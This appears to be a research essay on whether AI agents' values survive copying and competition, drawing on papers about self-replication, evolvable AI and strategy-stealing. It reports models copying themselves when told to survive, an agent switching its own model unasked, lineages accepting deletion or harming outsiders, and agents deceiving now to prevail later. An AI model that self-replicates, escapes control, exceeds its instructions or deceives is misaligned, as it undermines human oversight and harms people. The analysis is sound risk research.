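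In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that digital error correction could let advanced AI systems keep the same goals for millions of years or longer. A system would store its goals in several places and regularly repair damaged copies from the others. If each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between repairs, a majority vote among three copies gets a particular bit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies the figure is about one in 100 million, and each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 300 times rarer.

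The argument is simplest if a system's goals are stored in a separate file that it can keep while everything else changes. Today's language models have no such file, because training spreads their dispositions over the same weights as their knowledge and skills. An owner can preserve a model's values exactly by freezing all its weights, but the model then stops improving while competitors' models get better.

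*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can replicate and evolve, and that selection lowers their mutation rates. Unlike any organism, a language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which Hintze notes may limit its evolution. Besides copying its weights, a model can reproduce by training a new model on text it has written, which gives differences more opportunity to arise. Hintze considers this technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

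### What exact copying stops, and how variation returns

Exact copying ends mutation accumulation. An agent's unused disposition to refuse help with a weapon could pass through a million copies undamaged.

Selection continues, though, wherever lineages already differ. In Price's equation, exact copying removes the term for differences between parents and their copies but leaves the covariance between a trait and growth. If a value slows a lineage's growth, agents without that value can still take over, even if they start out very rare.

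If every agent holds the value and nobody introduces a variant without it, selection cannot remove it, however much it slows the agents down. Exact copying also preserves harmful dispositions. It rules out a chance mutation like the one that restored cooperation in the *Myxococcus* strain Phoenix, although an owner who has kept an older file can restore a lost value directly.

In practice, developers constantly introduce variants:

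| Source of variation | What changes | What a checksum of the weights would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on new data | The weights | That they changed, but not whether the values did |
| A rewritten prompt | The agent's instructions | Nothing |
| Memory | What the agent has stored from earlier tasks | Nothing |
| A new model | All the weights | That the model is different, but not which values it holds |

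Agents can introduce changes too. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that an agent replaced its own underlying model without anyone telling it to.

These changes can be much larger than a typical mutation. They can also be deliberate, and an agent can pass on what it has learned, whereas bacteria mostly depend on random mutations. Agents can therefore lose a value much faster than bacteria lose a trait. Repair can also be faster if someone notices the loss and wants to reverse it.

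Another difference, which Boudry and Friederich point out, is that developers borrow ideas from one another, so improvements spread between lineages as well as from parent to copy. Bacteria also exchange genes, but Lenski's populations reproduced without sex, which is why the loss of ribose use could spread by hitchhiking on unrelated improvements. If a developer can copy a rival's improvement without the rest of the agent, they need not copy the rival agent's values. Copying whole agents or whole prompts doesn't give this protection, as the loss of founding lineages in the token market showed.

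### Domesticated or evolving in the wild?

The danger these variants pose depends partly on who chooses among them, which was the subject of a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control.

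The researchers worry that AI evolution under human control could become evolution outside it. Breeders of animals and plants have selected traits that don't affect human control over reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Imperfect attempts at control increase the danger because they favour AI that evades them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the researchers' main recommendation that people keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

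The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is domesticated. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and still not evolve much like a wild organism. The more that intelligent designers direct the process, the less reason we have to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. Designers and customers may prefer obedient systems, which would make obedience spread.

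In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the reply, Boudry answers several of the warning's points. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues also argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, its evolution resembles ecology more than breeding. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes without central control. Such variety should make it less likely that all AI evolves towards one selfish type.

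In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

Exact copying weakens this response. A dangerous trait in one dog affects that dog and some of its descendants, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy from the start. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. Its copies would fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

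Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deception, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is true if the developer ignores such results or trains against them, but less so if a firm copies the agents that win the most contracts. A successful lie then helps determine which prompt the next agents inherit, even if no one intends it to.

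Domestication is therefore a better answer to fears of power-hungry AI than to value erosion. The token market was domesticated in Boudry's sense, because researchers set the payments and controlled every copy, yet it removed most of the agents' accuracy. Boudry accepts that people can breed AI for profit or harmful purposes and attributes the damage to their intentions rather than blind evolution, but a value that nobody rewards can disappear in either case.

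In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees with Boudry that language models lack an evolved drive to survive or dominate. They get their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from their training text. This makes a spontaneous struggle for power less likely. But a population can lose an inherited disposition even if none of its members wants to survive, as the experiments with RNA show.

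Boudry agrees that some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close that danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls.

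### How far agents copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the application code and the software environment. By this definition, a program that only starts another session with the same online model has not replicated.

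Models have met much of this definition in tests. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Müller and colleagues cite work by Pan's group as an example of self-replication without explicit prompting. The prompt that Wired quotes doesn't mention copying, but a person still made the important decision by telling the model to survive, a goal that copying serves.

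*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that copies could make further copies, and that success rates rose from 0–6% for some older leading models to 33% for GPT-5.4. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

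A self-copying lineage grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before someone shuts it down. That takes more than three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. Success rates in simplified tests probably overstate what models could achieve against ordinary defences, but they show that models are quickly getting better at copying themselves.

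Even a growing lineage would not necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because the viruses reproduce without mutation. An AI agent that copied its weights exactly and started each copy with the same prompt and an empty memory would be similar. Evolution would begin if the copies kept different memories, rewrote their instructions or switched models, and some of these changes helped them spread. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but warn that it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible.

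For now, then, the relevant selection is mostly the kind that people carry out when they choose which agents to run, copy and modify.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves for their lineage

Identical copies have a strong evolutionary reason to help one another. If an agent helps only members of its own lineage, and all of them carry the same disposition to help, relatedness is 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection then favours any sacrifice that gains the lineage more than it loses, even if the helper is deleted.

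Bacteria that descend from one cell can be as closely related as copies of an AI agent, and many *Myxococcus* cells die while others become spores. But bacterial lineages keep producing mutants, some of which cheat. An AI lineage can avoid this by regularly returning to a saved state.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how this might work among emulations, which are uploaded human minds. An emulation could save its state when it was rested and alert. A fresh copy would then do each short task and accept deletion afterward, freeing the computer for another copy. Shulman estimated that this could make emulations several times as productive on short tasks. A lineage could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Lineages whose members resisted deletion would lose these advantages.

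Shulman calls such a lineage a superorganism. Its members might accept deletion for different reasons. Some might regard a recent copy as a continuation of themselves, while others might put their shared aims first, as a soldier does. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Developers already start and stop language-model instances at will, so they can use much of this method without persuading the instances to accept deletion.

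Regular deletion also protects values. Copies that work for a long time could change as their experiences diverge, but a copy that returns to its saved state after a day has little time to change. The saved state preserves every value in the file, including those that give the lineage no advantage. Resetting copies is stricter than the single-colony bottleneck that experimenters use to keep bacterial groups uniform, because it removes new variants as well as old ones.

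None of this protects outsiders. Suppose n lineages of equal size compete for the same fixed resources, and each inherits a disposition to help only itself. Two random agents share a disposition with probability 1/n, while agents from different lineages never do. The formula for relatedness then gives

r between lineages = (0 − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n) = −1/(n − 1).

A negative r means that helping an outsider lowers the lineage's share, unless the outsider returns the favour, and that selection can favour harming outsiders. With ten lineages, r is about −0.11, so selection favours harm if the victim loses more than nine times as much as the attacker. With two, r is −1, and the victim only has to lose more than the attacker. In a market that runs on copies of a few models, agents could therefore cooperate very well within their own lineage and have strong incentives to harm other lineages. Repeated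 dealings, reputations and laws could counteract those incentives.

In an extreme example from Shulman, two powers each have weapons that could destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would see those losses as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat them as routine deletion and replace the lost members with new copies, on hardware built with the spoils of war.

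Competition between lineages can also undo the protection that saved states provide. If a modification makes copies more productive but might change their values, a lineage that refuses it may fall behind one that takes the risk. Shulman warns that this pressure could force lineages to adopt risky changes and eventually produce a population that earlier people would have considered worthless. One remedy is for lineages to form joint teams that enforce agreements on all of them and whose members are all regularly restored to a saved state. Shulman notes that the same methods could support a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian government.

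### Competing now to serve a value later

An agent with foresight might put off acting on its values until it has won the competition, whereas a bacterium cannot keep a currently useless trait in anticipation of needing it later. If this strategy worked, competition would not favour bad values over good ones.

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" examines this idea using the term "strategy-stealing", from an essay by Paul Christiano. Suppose one agent wants to create happiness and another wants to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so the happiness agent can copy everything the paperclip agent does to get them. The two differ only in how they finally use those resources.

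Carlsmith separates failures of strategy-stealing from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. All sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make an agreement, even if enforcing it is hard. A side whose values give it an advantage has no reason to agree to give that advantage up.

Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The agents that value happiness or paperclips would not do this, because they need the galaxy's resources to produce those things. They could match the locust's speed only by burning the resources they are competing for.

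More ordinary values can fail in the same way. In the table, an agent competes for 50 cycles against a ruthless rival that starts with equal resources. The resource percentages are invented.

| How the agent treats its value | Its resources after 50 cycles, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| Spends 10% of its resources on the value every cycle | 0.5% |
| Puts the value off completely | 100% |
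| Puts it off, but spends 1% per cycle checking that its copies still hold it | 61% |
| Rejects a tactic that gives the rival 5% more resources per cycle | 8.7% |

Postponement solves the problem in the second row. The third row covers the case where keeping a value uses resources even before the agent acts on it. Checking identical copies with a checksum takes almost no resources, but checking whether a new model has the same values as the old one is much harder. Carlsmith lists the saving from skipping such checks as one way strategy-stealing can fail.

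The fourth row concerns values about conduct, which an agent cannot postpone without violating them. An agent that wants a more honest world might decide to deceive people now and promote honesty later, but one that values not deceiving people cannot do this. Many of the values most exposed to competition concern conduct, including honest reporting, fair treatment of rivals and care to avoid harming third parties. Carlsmith also points out that enemies can exploit an agent's desire to protect vulnerable people, and that an agent that stops to ask whether its plan would cause suffering may lose to one that never asks.

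Postponing good behaviour has another drawback when people choose which agents to copy. Until the contest ends, an agent that hides its good values behaves just like a ruthless one, so customers and developers who would favour those values cannot reward them. They also have no good reason to trust an agent that says it will behave better after it wins.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about some parts of this picture. Even locust-like agents would need intelligence and advanced technology, so consciousness might survive among them if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious. Some of Carlsmith's acquaintances believe that defence will be easier than attack in space, which would let slower agents keep what they have settled. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be confident of this.

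Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to prevent locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful. These limits might include bans on creating certain agents or restrictions on growth and reproduction. They would require a great deal of foresight and control, and that control could lead to stagnation or tyranny.
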